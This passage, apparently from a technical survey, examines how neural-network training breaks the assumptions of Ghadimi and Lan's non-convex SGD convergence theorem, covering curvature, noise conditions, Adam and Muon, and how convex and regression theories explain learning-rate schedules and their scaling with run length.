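Theorem 2.1 needs only the full objective f to be smooth, and not the loss on each minibatch. So small-batch SGD may satisfy η < 2/L along its path when full-batch gradient descent does not. But if L still moves with η, this rescues less than it seems to. Suppose that the sharpness always settles at half the threshold, so that L = 1/η. For a constant rate, the bound of Theorem 2.1 becomes

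2Δ/(Tη) + σ²

The second part no longer depends on η. The original argument for a rate proportional to 1/√T was that smaller steps reduce the effect of noise, but here the higher curvature cancels that benefit entirely.

Similar behaviour occurs in large models. Measuring their sharpness takes too much computation, so *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Computing it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, this measure fell early in training and then rose for the rest of the 4-trillion-token run, while the learning rate was falling. This shows that curvature rose, but not that the model was at a threshold. In smaller language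 models, where Kalra and colleagues could also measure sharpness directly, sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed near the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed.

### Relaxed smoothness

One way to repair the theory is to let curvature grow with the gradient:

‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ L_0 + L_1‖∇f(θ)‖

Jingzhao Zhang and co-authors introduced this condition, called (L_0, L_1)-smoothness. The double well ¼(θ² − 1)² satisfies it with L_0 = 5.1 and L_1 = 1, although no single smoothness constant L holds for that function on the whole line.

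The condition gives a reason for gradient clipping, which caps the length of each step. At θ = 10, the slope of the double well is 990. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ to −89, and the next moves it to about 70,000. With a rate of 1/(L_0 + L_1‖∇f‖) instead, the first step moves θ by just under 1. A step under this rule is never longer than 1/L_1, however steep the function is.

Some convergence theorems hold without a fixed bound on curvature. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) describes an earlier proof that SGD with a constant learning rate converges when curvature grows more slowly than the square of the gradient norm. The proof shows that gradients stay bounded along SGD's path, which bounds the curvature there.

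Cohen and colleagues object that the loss falls at every step in the original convergence proof for gradient descent under relaxed smoothness, but not at the edge of stability. Relaxed smoothness allows for functions with no global smoothness constant L, but that proof does not cover training at typical learning rates.

It can also give the wrong advice about warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate at the start of training. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, point out that gradient norms sometimes grow early in training, in which case the condition calls for a falling rate. They propose to let curvature grow with the loss instead:

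‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ H_0 + H_1(f(θ) − f*)

This allows a larger learning rate as the loss falls. In the model with loss (1 − uv)², the idea works for only part of the path to the minimum. As u = v increases from zero, the loss falls from 1 to ¼ and the curvature falls from 2 to 1. From there to the minimum, the loss keeps falling but the curvature rises to 4.

Alimisis and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At first, curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, it began to rise after about 20 per cent of the total fall in loss. So the condition is informative about warm-up but not about most of training. For general non-convex functions, their theorem improves only the constants compared with a fixed rate. The improvement is larger under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which makes every stationary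 point a global minimum. There, the number of steps with their warm-up scales with the sum of the starting gap and log(1/ε), whereas with a fixed rate it can be proportional to their product, up to a logarithm of the gap.

### Bounded variance

In the toy problem with data 1, 2 and 6, the noise has the same variance everywhere because all three losses have the same curvature. That is unusual even for least squares. Suppose instead there are two examples, with losses ½θ² and (3/2)θ². Their gradients are θ and 3θ, so the mean gradient is 2θ and the variance is θ². The variance is 100 at θ = 10 and a million at θ = 1000, and no constant σ² bounds it for every θ.

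This violation is fairly harmless, since the noise is large only where the gradient is large too. The variance here is a quarter of the squared gradient, and so it meets the condition that Li and colleagues used for cosine schedules, a variance of at most a‖∇f‖² + b. Khaled and Richtárik proposed a weaker condition in 2020, which also lets the noise grow with the objective:

E‖g_t‖² ≤ 2A(f(θ_t) − f*) + B‖∇f(θ_t)‖² + C

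This allows for places where the full gradient is small but the loss is high and individual examples still pull strongly in different directions. To see what it does to the proof, put it into the smoothness inequality for one step:

E f(θ_{t+1}) ≤ f(θ_t) − η(1 − LBη/2)‖∇f(θ_t)‖² + LAη²(f(θ_t) − f*) + LCη²/2

The only new kind of term is the one with A, which can increase the gap f(θ_t) − f* by a factor of at most 1 + LAη² per step. If η = c/√T, these factors multiply to at most e^(LAc²) over the whole run, which does not depend on T. The bound therefore still shrinks at the 1/√T rate, but with a larger constant. That constant is exponential in c², so a learning rate that is much too high could make the bound useless.

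If the individual losses are non-negative and smooth, no separate assumption about noise is necessary. Lei, Hu and Tang (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Learning without Bounded Gradient Assumptions*, use the fact that the squared gradient norm of such a loss is at most 2L times the loss, where L is the smoothness constant. Averaging over examples gives E‖g_t‖² ≤ 2Lf(θ_t). They prove that the smallest expected squared gradient norm in the first T steps is at most a constant divided by the sum of the learning rates, provided that the sum of their squares stays finite as T grows. With learning rates slightly below 1/√t, this bound is 1/√T up to a power of log T. They also show that the expected gradient norm at the last iterate goes to zero, but not how fast.

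These results cover models that are linear in fixed features, with a possibly non-convex loss. The argument doesn't apply directly to deep networks, because their individual losses, such as (1 − uv)², aren't smooth over the whole space.

### A common misreading of the 2013 paper

Lei and colleagues state Ghadimi and Lan's noise condition correctly in a remark after their main theorem, as a bound on the variance. But in their introduction and their discussion of related work, they describe it as a bound on the gradients themselves. The two are different, because

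E‖g_t‖² = ‖∇f(θ_t)‖² + the variance of g_t

A bound on E‖g_t‖² limits the true gradient as well as the noise. In the toy problem, the variance is constant, but the squared gradient is a million at θ = 1003. Ghadimi and Lan's theorem applies to this problem, whereas a theorem that assumes bounded gradients does not. The confusion may come from convex theory, where Nemirovski and colleagues bounded E‖g_t‖² by G².

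The misreading also makes it easy to miss the limit on the learning rate. If E‖g_t‖² ≤ G² everywhere, the proof gives a bound of (2Δ + LG²Q)/(2S), which holds for any positive learning rates. If only the variance is bounded, the rates must stay below 2/L.

### Heavy-tailed noise

On a finite dataset, the variance at any one θ is finite, because the gradient estimate has only finitely many possible values. Heavy tails are still a practical problem if a few examples have far larger gradients than the rest. The theorem then holds only with a very large σ, which makes its learning rate small and its guarantee weak.

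Clipping limits the effect of extreme gradient estimates but introduces bias. In the toy problem, the three estimates at the minimum θ = 3 are 2, 1 and −3, which average to zero. If SGD clips them to a size of at most 2, they average to 1/3. The clipped estimates average to zero at θ = 2.5, where the true gradient is −0.5.

A higher clipping level reduces the bias but increases the noise. If E‖g_t‖^p is at most M for some p between 1 and 2, clipping at τ limits the second moment to Mτ^(2−p) and the bias to M/τ^(p−1). Proofs for clipped SGD balance the two by using a larger τ for longer runs. Heavier tails still worsen the convergence rate, as in the theorem of Tyurin and colleagues on Adam.

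### Adam and Muon

People usually train large models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides each coordinate by an estimate of its recent size.

The theorem would still apply if the divisors were fixed, because dividing the gradient by fixed numbers is equivalent to running SGD in rescaled coordinates, with different values of L and σ. But Adam computes its divisors from the same noisy gradients it divides, so its steps are biased. With no memory of past gradients, each update is the sign of the current gradient times the learning rate. On the data 1, 2 and 6, this method hovers around the median, 2, where the true gradient is −1. Longer averages reduce the bias, so proofs for Adam must account for its memory as well as its learning rate.

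Cohen and colleagues list more than a dozen papers with convergence analyses of adaptive methods, and by the 2026 theorem of Tyurin and colleagues, Adam has the same convergence rate as SGD if the noise has finite variance. With weight decay, however, training can stop where the gradient of f is not zero. Without noise or momentum, AdamW stops where the rescaled gradient equals −λθ, where λ is the weight-decay strength, and this is nonzero unless θ is zero.

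Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. It replaces the nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient with 1, so the size of a step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Without noise or momentum, the argument behind Theorem 2.1 adapts easily. If the gradient is a matrix of rank at most r, a Muon step lowers f by at least

η‖∇f‖_* − Lrη²/2

where ‖∇f‖_* is the sum of the singular values of the gradient. Adding up T steps shows that the average of this norm is at most Δ/(Tη) + Lrη/2, which is smallest at η = √(2Δ/(LrT)). So the rate should be proportional to 1/√T here too, but for a different reason. SGD needs smaller steps on longer runs because of noise, whereas Muon needs them because its steps don't shrink as the gradient does.

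Noise biases Muon's steps in the same way as Adam's, so this calculation alone doesn't cover real training. The newer theorems about warm-up don't cover it either. Alimisis and colleagues leave Adam, AdamW and Muon to future work.

### Reshuffled data

People usually shuffle the dataset and go through it in the shuffled order, which breaks the assumption that each gradient estimate equals the true gradient on average, given the earlier steps. In the toy problem, once SGD has used examples 1 and 2, the next one has to be 6.

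Breaking the assumption helps in this case, because the errors 2, 1 and −3 nearly cancel over a full pass. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the typical distance from the minimum at the end of each pass is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for independent draws. A proof for reshuffled data can use this cancellation by treating a whole pass as one step, but the parameters must move little enough during the pass for the errors to cancel. Reshuffling makes no difference for language models that see each document only once, in random order.

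### Whether gradients become small

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested the theorem's conclusion. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold every 30 epochs. Within each stage the loss levelled off, but the norm of the full gradient stayed roughly the same instead of approaching zero. The gradient noise grew during training. They saw the same pattern in Transformer-XL, a language model, on text from Wikipedia.

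The researchers estimated the gradient norm from large samples because computing the gradient over the whole dataset took too much computation. Sampling error makes the estimate too large, but it doesn't explain the result. In one check on ImageNet, the estimate fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with the largest, about 160,000 images, and by then it had almost stopped changing.

At a constant learning rate, this does not yet contradict Theorem 2.1, whose bound on the squared norm levels off at

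Lησ²/(2 − Lη)

If L and σ were fixed, though, a rate ten times lower would reduce this level at least tenfold. Zhang and colleagues instead found larger gradients at the lower rate. With a constant rate of 0.1, the gradient norm was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for most of training, and with 0.01 it was roughly 0.6 to 1.2. The noise level was also higher at 0.01, about 8 to 10 instead of 3 to 4. Extending the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs made no clear difference after about epoch 50. A rate of 0.001 gave even larger gradients, but they did not extend that run, and its loss was still falling.

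The edge of stability offers an explanation. Once the loss has levelled off, the average progress from the gradient must equal the average damage from curvature. If λ is the typical curvature along a step, this means that

‖∇f‖² ≈ ½ηλ(‖∇f‖² + σ²)

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar relation, which they describe as heuristic. If ηλ stays at 0.1, for example, the gradient norm stays at about 23 per cent of σ, whatever the learning rate η. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the gradient only if λ and σ don't rise enough to offset the change.

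On CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, the network fitted the training data almost perfectly, and the gradient norm did fall to about zero. With cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient vanishes as the model becomes certain of the right answer, so the noise vanishes as well. Large language models can't reach that state, because the next word in a text is often unpredictable.

Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker kind of convergence that doesn't require smoothness. For certain networks with weight decay, the average change in the loss per step tends to zero. This is consistent with their experiments, but it is a modest guarantee, since the same is true of any loss that stays within fixed limits.

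### Gradients that grow late in training

The gradient norm can even increase towards the end of a run. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, using AdamW and a cosine schedule, and the gradient norm more than doubled late in training. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect.

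Defazio traces the increase to weight decay and normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a constant has no effect on the model's output. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to those weights, and a gradient step always makes them longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. For SGD, the two effects balance when

‖g‖/‖θ‖ = √(2λ/η)

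where θ and g are the layer's weights and minibatch gradient, and λ is the weight-decay strength. When the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its peak, the ratio at which they balance rises tenfold. The actual ratio lags behind, because training also slows down.

To fix this, Defazio lowers the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the balance point constant. This change removed most of the late increase and lowered the loss. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SGD and momentum, the same correction removed the sharp rise at the end but not the slow rise over the whole run.

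These are norms of minibatch gradients, which are mostly noise, so they don't directly test a theorem about the full gradient. But the cause Defazio identifies also affects the full gradient. Halving the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but doubles the gradient with respect to those weights and quadruples the curvature. The gradient norm can therefore rise or fall while the predictions stay the same. Weight decay also makes it doubtful that a stationary point exists. If SGD minimises f plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², the penalty's gradient, λθ, is perpendicular to the gradient of f for these weights. The two can't cancel, so the penalised objective has no stationary point, except possibly where these weights are zero and normalisation breaks down.

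## Learning-rate schedules in use, and the theories that explain them

Neural-network training breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem could still be a good guide to choosing a schedule. It predicts that the learning rate should stay constant within a run and be proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps in the run. Both predictions are easy to compare with practice.

### Schedules in common use

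Most large training runs start with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises linearly to its peak η over the first W steps, so that η_t = ηt/W. The warm-up is usually short. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, follow the recipe for GPT-3 and warm up for 1 per cent of the run or 1,000 steps, whichever is longer. Three decay schedules are common after that. With t counted from the end of the warm-up, they are:

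| Schedule | Learning rate η_t |
|---|---|
| Cosine decay | η(1 + cos(πt/T))/2 |
| Linear decay | η(1 − t/T) |
| Warmup-stable-decay | η up to step T_0, then η(T − t)/(T − T_0) |

Cosine decay is the most popular schedule for language models, according to *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025). It usually stops at a tenth of the peak learning rate rather than at zero.

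Warmup-stable-decay is attractive because its constant part does not depend on T. To train for longer, one can resume from the last checkpoint before the final decay, called the cooldown. The cooldown took up 30 per cent of the run for the models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which gives 35 per cent for Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model.

### The case for citing Ghadimi and Lan

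Ghadimi and Lan's theorem doesn't need convexity, and unlike the older asymptotic theorems it gives a learning rate for a run of fixed length.

The same approach works for newer optimisers. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, start from a non-convex bound on the gradient norm for methods whose steps have a fixed length, including Muon and a simplified form of Adam. At a fixed batch size b and fixed momentum, and leaving out constants, the bound for long runs is

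Δ/(ηT) + σ/√b + Lη

The best η is again proportional to 1/√T. The noise term doesn't contain η, so this scaling comes from the fixed step length, as in the earlier calculation for Muon.

Theorem 2.1 does not explain the shape of the schedules used in practice. A constant rate minimises its bound, but people decay the rate to a tenth of its peak or to zero, and constant rates do badly. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, compared schedules on ten deep-learning problems, tuning the peak rate separately for each schedule. On ImageNet, the test error was 33.0 per cent with a constant rate and 23.1 per cent with linear decay. For a small GPT-style model, the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 20.2 with a constant rate and 18.6 with linear decay. The constant rate matched linear decay only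 on a recommendation system.

Some papers still use bounds like Ghadimi and Lan's to support decay. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* proves one for decaying learning rates and notes that it goes to zero under the Robbins–Monro conditions, which rule out a constant rate over an endless run. This shows only that a decaying schedule can converge. For any fixed number of steps T, a constant rate minimises this bound too.

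One could try to justify decay by letting the noise level in the theorem change during training. If the variance at step t is at most σ_t², the same proof works with the sum of σ_t²η_t² in place of σ²Q, and the best rates on long runs are then proportional to 1/σ_t². Zhang and colleagues saw gradient noise grow during training. If σ_t tripled, this argument would justify reducing the learning rate ninefold, but not to zero. The decay may also have caused some of the growth, since the noise in their experiments was larger at lower learning rates.

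### Why the last iterate favours linear decay

The main rival theory assumes that f is convex and bounds the loss of the final model. Let D_X be the distance from the starting point to a minimum θ*, and suppose that E‖g_t‖² ≤ G². If SGD uses the constant rate c = D_X/(G√T), the average of the T points it visits has an expected error in f of at most D_XG/√T, as Nemirovski and colleagues showed. Each gradient g_t affects only the T − t points that come after it, so the average is

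θ_1 − c Σ(1 − t/T) g_t

SGD with the linearly decaying rate c(1 − t/T) ends at a point given by the same formula as the average iterate, except that the gradients are taken at different points, so linear decay resembles averaging. Defazio and colleagues prove that the last iterate under linear decay has the same guarantee as the average, an expected error of at most D_XG/√T.

Their argument can be reduced to a few lines. Let θ_t be the points that SGD visits with linear decay. Let z_t be an imaginary second path that starts at the same place and uses the same gradients g_t, but with the constant rate c. Rearranging the two update rules gives

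z_t − θ* = (θ_t − θ*) + Σ_{s<t} a_s(θ_t − θ_s), where a_s = s/(T − s) − (s − 1)/(T − s + 1)

Every a_s is positive. Now multiply both sides by g_t. By convexity, g_t·(θ_t − θ_s) is on average at least f(θ_t) − f(θ_s), and the same holds with θ* in place of θ_s. When these inequalities are added up over all T steps, the values of f at every point before the last cancel, leaving

T·E[f(θ_T) − f*] ≤ E Σ g_t·(z_t − θ*)

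Tracking the squared distance from z_t to θ* in the usual way shows that the right-hand side is at most D_X²/(2c) + cTG²/2. With the chosen c, this bound equals D_XG√T, and dividing by T gives the result.

No method can guarantee a smaller error for all convex functions with gradients bounded in this way. *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a similar result for smooth convex functions with an added convex term, such as a penalty. Linear decay from an initial rate of D_X/(σ√(T + 1)) achieves the best possible leading constant in the error bound, so only the bound's smaller terms can be improved.

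The proof uses convexity to compare the loss at different points on the path, which Ghadimi and Lan never need to do. But Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) point out in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* that the convexity inequality only has to hold between points on the path and between those points and the minimum. A neural network's loss could satisfy that while being non-convex elsewhere.

### Comparing shapes under the two theories

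For a general schedule, Defazio and colleagues' bound on the expected error of the last iterate is

(D_X² + G²Q)/(2S) + (G²/2) Σ_{k<T} (η_k/S_{k+1})·(Q_k/S_k)

where S_k and Q_k are the sums of the learning rates and of their squares from step k to the end. The first part is the familiar bound for an average. The second part is the price of using the last iterate, and it is large if the learning rate is still high when little training remains. For a constant rate η, it equals (ηG²/2)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(T − 1)), which grows like log T. Linear decay keeps it to about (2/3)ηG² for any T.

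The table compares the two theories at a million steps, using the best peak learning rate for each schedule shape. The middle column is the factor κ from Theorem 2.1, and the last column is the corresponding factor multiplying D_XG/√T in the convex bound. The two columns measure different things, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Shape | Ghadimi and Lan | Convex, last iterate |
|---|---|---|
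| Constant | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| 1/√t | 1.90 | 3.41 |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last fifth | 1.03 | 2.16 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 1.22 | 2.06 |
| Linear decay to zero | 1.15 | 2.00 |

The constant rate is best in the non-convex column and worst in the convex column. The three schedules used in practice are within 8 per cent of one another in the convex column, which fits the common finding that they perform similarly. The general formula is a little loose. For linear decay it gives a factor of 2, while the direct proof above gives 1.

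Bu and colleagues use the convex bound to test schedules. They set the peak rate to 1/√T and check whether the bound falls as 1/√T. Linear decay, cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay pass, and the constant and 1/√t schedules fail. The test puts the 1/√t schedule at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its rates already fall during training, and dividing them by √T makes them sum to only about 2, however long the run. With a better peak rate, its bound exceeds the 1/√T rate only by a factor that grows like √(log T), as does the bound for the constant schedule.

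Convex theory can also produce a warm-up. If the gradient norms were known in advance, the best schedule would be

η_t ∝ w_t(w_{t+1} + ... + w_T), where w_t = 1/‖g_t‖²

If the gradient norms are constant, this schedule is linear decay. If the norms are three times larger at the start of training, the first learning rates are nine times smaller than linear decay would make them. Defazio and colleagues take the norms from an earlier run and smooth them. Many of the resulting schedules have a warm-up, and some fall faster near the end, where gradients grow. The new schedule could change the gradient norms, but Defazio and colleagues found that the smoothed norms stayed much the same.

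### Testing the convex theory on neural networks

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the convex bound with language-model training. With warmup-stable-decay, the loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant, then drops suddenly during the cooldown. The last-iterate bound shows the same sudden drop, but an ordinary bound on the best iterate does not.

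In their best test, Schaipp and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps with many combinations of peak learning rate and cooldown length. The best peaks agreed almost perfectly with the convex theory, which predicts that the best peak for linear decay is about twice the best peak for a schedule with a 20 per cent cooldown. Theorem 2.1 gives a ratio of about 1.6. Linear decay also gave a lower final loss, 2.9535 against 2.9660 for the best run with a 20 per cent cooldown.

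They then used the theory to set the learning rate when extending a training run. The peak rate of 0.001, tuned for a 50,000-step run, would be too high for a longer one. Under the theory, the rate should be cut at the point where the first cooldown would have started, to 0.525 of its value for a run twice as long and to 0.375 for one four times as long. On models with 124 and 210 million parameters, these cuts lowered the final loss by around 0.01. They estimate that getting the same improvement without the cuts would take 6 to 7 per cent more training.

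The sudden drop appears in the bound only if the norms of the noisy gradient estimates g_t do not go to zero. This does not contradict Ghadimi and Lan's theorem, which is about the true gradient.

Bu and colleagues replaced D_X, G and the minimum loss with numbers fitted to training runs, then tested the theory at larger scales. The fitted formula predicted the second half of the loss curve from the first half for an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model, using several optimisers and schedules. They also trained GPT-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters using cosine decay and a peak learning rate proportional to 1/√T. The final loss was roughly linear in 1/√T, and a line fitted to shorter runs remained accurate for runs about 80 times longer.

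This is good evidence about the loss but weaker evidence about the learning rate. According to their theory, the loss should fall as 1/√T for any multiple of the 1/√T learning rate, even a bad one. They tried six multiples between 0.01 and 30, which are a factor of five apart on average. Over an 80-fold change in length, a learning rate that fell as T^(−0.32) would differ from one that fell as T^(−0.5) by a factor of only 2.2, and a search this coarse could easily miss that difference.

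Nobody knows why a convex theory fits so well. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation, and Bu and colleagues also leave the question open. Schaipp and colleagues' theorem is about SGD, while their language models use AdamW. Support for the theory comes from its successful predictions of shapes and peak learning rates rather than from its assumptions.

### Noise that fades

Another group of theories explains decay by the time at which noise enters the run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, study linear regression on a large set of features whose importance follows a power law. Up to constants, the final error is

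(1 + S)^(−α) + Σ η_t²(1 + S_{t+1})^(−(2 − 1/β))

Here α is larger for easier tasks, β is smaller for models with more capacity, and S_{t+1} is again the sum of the learning rates after step t. The first term falls as training makes progress. The second resembles Q, but each step's noise counts for less if a lot of training follows it, whereas in Theorem 2.1 noise at the first step counts as much as noise at the last. Because early noise can fade in this bound, it makes sense to take large steps first and small ones later.

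In this theory, the best schedule depends on the task. If α is above 1 − 1/β, the rate should decay from the start, in proportion to (1 − t/T)^(2β−1). With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, the shape is (1 − t/T)³ and the peak is proportional to 1/T^(1/3). If α is below 1 − 1/β, progress is so slow that the rate should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run and decay only near the end, as in warmup-stable-decay, and the peak does not depend on T. So 1/√T is only one of many possible scales for the peak rate.

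The decay is delayed because of the stability limit. Without that limit, a higher peak with earlier decay would be better. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026), another regression analysis, finds that when the learning rate is tuned, the best cooldown lasts the whole run, which makes the schedule linear decay.

Li, Wang and colleagues also show that if a decreasing schedule has a fixed shape in absolute steps, as 1/√t does, its error falls more slowly than the best possible rate, even if its scale is retuned for each horizon T. Schedules that depend on t/T can reach the best rate, and their exact shape often makes little difference as long as they decay fast enough at the end.

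Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments. In their runs, two schedules with the same step sum S gave similar losses, but the one whose learning rate had fallen more had the lower loss, by an amount roughly proportional to the reduction. They refined this rule into a formula with seven constants, which they fitted to at most three runs and used to predict the loss curves of other schedules. The schedule they found by minimizing predicted loss kept the learning rate constant for a while and then decayed it. On a 400-million-parameter model, it beat both cosine decay and tuned versions of warmup-stable-decay.

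### Averaging instead of decay

If linear decay works by imitating averaging, real averaging should make decay unnecessary. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) tests this on language models. Its method keeps a fast-moving point z and the running average x of all values of z so far. It measures each gradient at y = 0.1z + 0.9x, updates z with that gradient, and returns x as the trained model. Averaging alone works badly on neural networks, but measuring the gradient close to the average makes it competitive.

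The method has no decay schedule and no planned end, so training can stop at any time. Its step size adapts to the loss and the gradient norm, but it still needs a warm-up. On a model with 500 million parameters and 1,000 training tokens per parameter, it took 31 per cent less training time to reach the same loss as the best schedules. With 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, it had no advantage in final loss.

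These results support the explanation that learning-rate decay substitutes for averaging. They support Ghadimi and Lan's constant rate less than they might seem to, because the theorem behind that rate covers a random point on the path, not the average of the points.

### Curvature and bad minima

Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stepsize anything*, derive a "budget-aware" schedule from curvature instead of noise. With a minimum rate of zero, it is

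η_t = 2η(1 + c_t)/(2φ + (2 − φ)(1 + c_t)), where c_t = cos((2t − 1)π/(2T))

The single parameter φ controls how quickly the rate falls, and φ = 2 gives cosine decay. The schedule comes from a worst-case problem. Suppose that f is a quadratic whose curvature λ in each direction lies somewhere between λ_min and λ_max, and that there is no noise. After T steps, the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature λ has been multiplied by

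(1 − η_1λ)(1 − η_2λ)...(1 − η_Tλ)

The rates that minimize the worst such product follow the formula with φ = 2λ_max/λ_min, once they are rescaled to run from about 1/λ_min down to about 1/λ_max.

This does not really explain decay, because the product is the same in any order, so the same rates in increasing order would solve the problem equally well. The link to cosine decay is also weak, because when φ = 2 all the curvatures are equal and the rescaled rate is a constant 1/λ. In experiments on OLMo language models with 36 to 300 million parameters, however, the schedule had the best average score and the best result on about half of the benchmarks.

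Decay may also help SGD find a better minimum. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, prove this for functions that, after some rotation, are sums of terms with a few variables each. Under further conditions, SGD with a decaying rate gets within ε of the global minimum value with probability at least 2/3, in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε and the number of parameters n. With a small fixed rate of order ε/n, the expected number of steps can be exponential in n.

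A rough calculation shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose f is the sum of 100 double-well functions, one per coordinate, each with one well deeper than the other. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, a fixed rate η leaves an excess loss of about η/4 per coordinate, so the total stays below 0.1 only if η is below about 0.004. The time to cross a barrier of height E grows like e^(2E/η). For a barrier of 0.25, this factor is about 10⁵⁴ at η = 0.004, but only about 150 at η = 0.1. A decaying schedule lets the coordinates cross the barriers while the rate is high and settle once it is low.

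The theorem compares decay only with small fixed rates. A large fixed rate could also cross the barriers, but it would not settle. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and a function that is a sum of small separate terms, whereas the parameters of a neural network interact far more. The result shows that decay can have a large advantage on some non-convex functions, but it does not show that this is why decay helps in deep learning.

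### Measured learning rates at different horizons

Theorem 2.1 predicts the scale of the learning rate better than the shape of the schedule, because the best learning rate does fall as runs get longer. Bjorck and colleagues measured this fall in more than 250 training runs, with cosine decay and a fixed batch size for each set of runs. For each model and number of training tokens, they tried several peak rates and fitted a parabola to the final loss to find the best one. They then fitted a power law in which the best rate is proportional to one over the number of tokens raised to some exponent. At a fixed batch size, tokens are proportional to steps, so Ghadimi and Lan's analysis gives an exponent of 0.5.

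| Parameters | Longest run, billions of tokens | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 800 | 0.70 |
| 125 million | 800 | 0.65 |
| 350 million | 400 | 0.38 |
| 760 million | 200 | 0.32 |
| 1.3 billion | 200 | 0.32 |
| 2.7 billion | 100 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion (Llama-1 design) | 100 | 0.30 |

The exponents lie on both sides of 0.5, and a joint fit to the models with 760 million to 2.7 billion parameters gives 0.32. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best rate at 100 billion tokens was 0.00023. Extrapolated to a trillion tokens, the fitted law gives 0.000115, while the 1/√T rule gives 0.000073. Meta trained the Llama-1 model at 0.0003, and Bjorck and colleagues estimate that this was more than 2.5 times too high and raised the loss by at most 0.027.

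Later measurements disagree in the same way. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) finds an exponent of 0.32 for a 208-million-parameter model trained on 10 to 166 billion tokens with a different optimisation method. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds an exponent of 1/2 too large and uses 1/3. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), however, finds that the best rate fell roughly as 1/√T. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also finds a power law and adopts Bjorck and colleagues' formula.

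Some of the variation could come from what else changes with the length of the run. Shulgin and colleagues calculate how the best learning rate should scale with the number of tokens N under different tuning rules:

| What changes as N grows | Best learning rate |
|---|---|
| Learning rate only | N^(−1/2) |
| Learning rate and batch size | N^(−1/4) |
| Learning rate and momentum | N^(−3/4) |
| All three | N^(−7/12) |

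This can't explain Bjorck and colleagues' results, however, because they kept both the batch size and the momentum fixed as runs got longer.

The limit on the learning rate is another possible explanation. Minimising the bound in Theorem 2.1 without the approximations used for long runs gives a constant rate that is near 1/L for short runs and gradually approaches D/(σ√T) as runs get longer. The exponent rises from 0 to 0.5 during this transition, and it is 0.32 when the best rate is about half of 1/L. The larger models in the table were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, so they may have been at an earlier stage of the transition. But this explanation cannot produce an exponent of 0.70, and it assumes that L is fixed, which is doubtful at the edge of stability.

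It also predicts that the exponent increases with longer runs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 22 to 707 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, using warmup-stable-decay. At larger scales, the best learning rate was higher than a power law fitted to shorter runs or smaller models would give. They attribute this to normalisation layers, which make the direction of the weights matter more than their size. At low learning rates, the size of the weights takes a long time to settle, and a higher rate shortens this time.

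They therefore measured the effective learning rate, how far a step moves the weights after rescaling them to length one, and found that it followed a power law more closely than the ordinary learning rate did. In one test, they predicted the best rate for their largest model from short runs that used 13 per cent of the full run's computation. The prediction based on the ordinary learning rate was too low, and matching the best loss would have taken 17 per cent more computation, compared with 1.2 per cent more using the effective learning rate.

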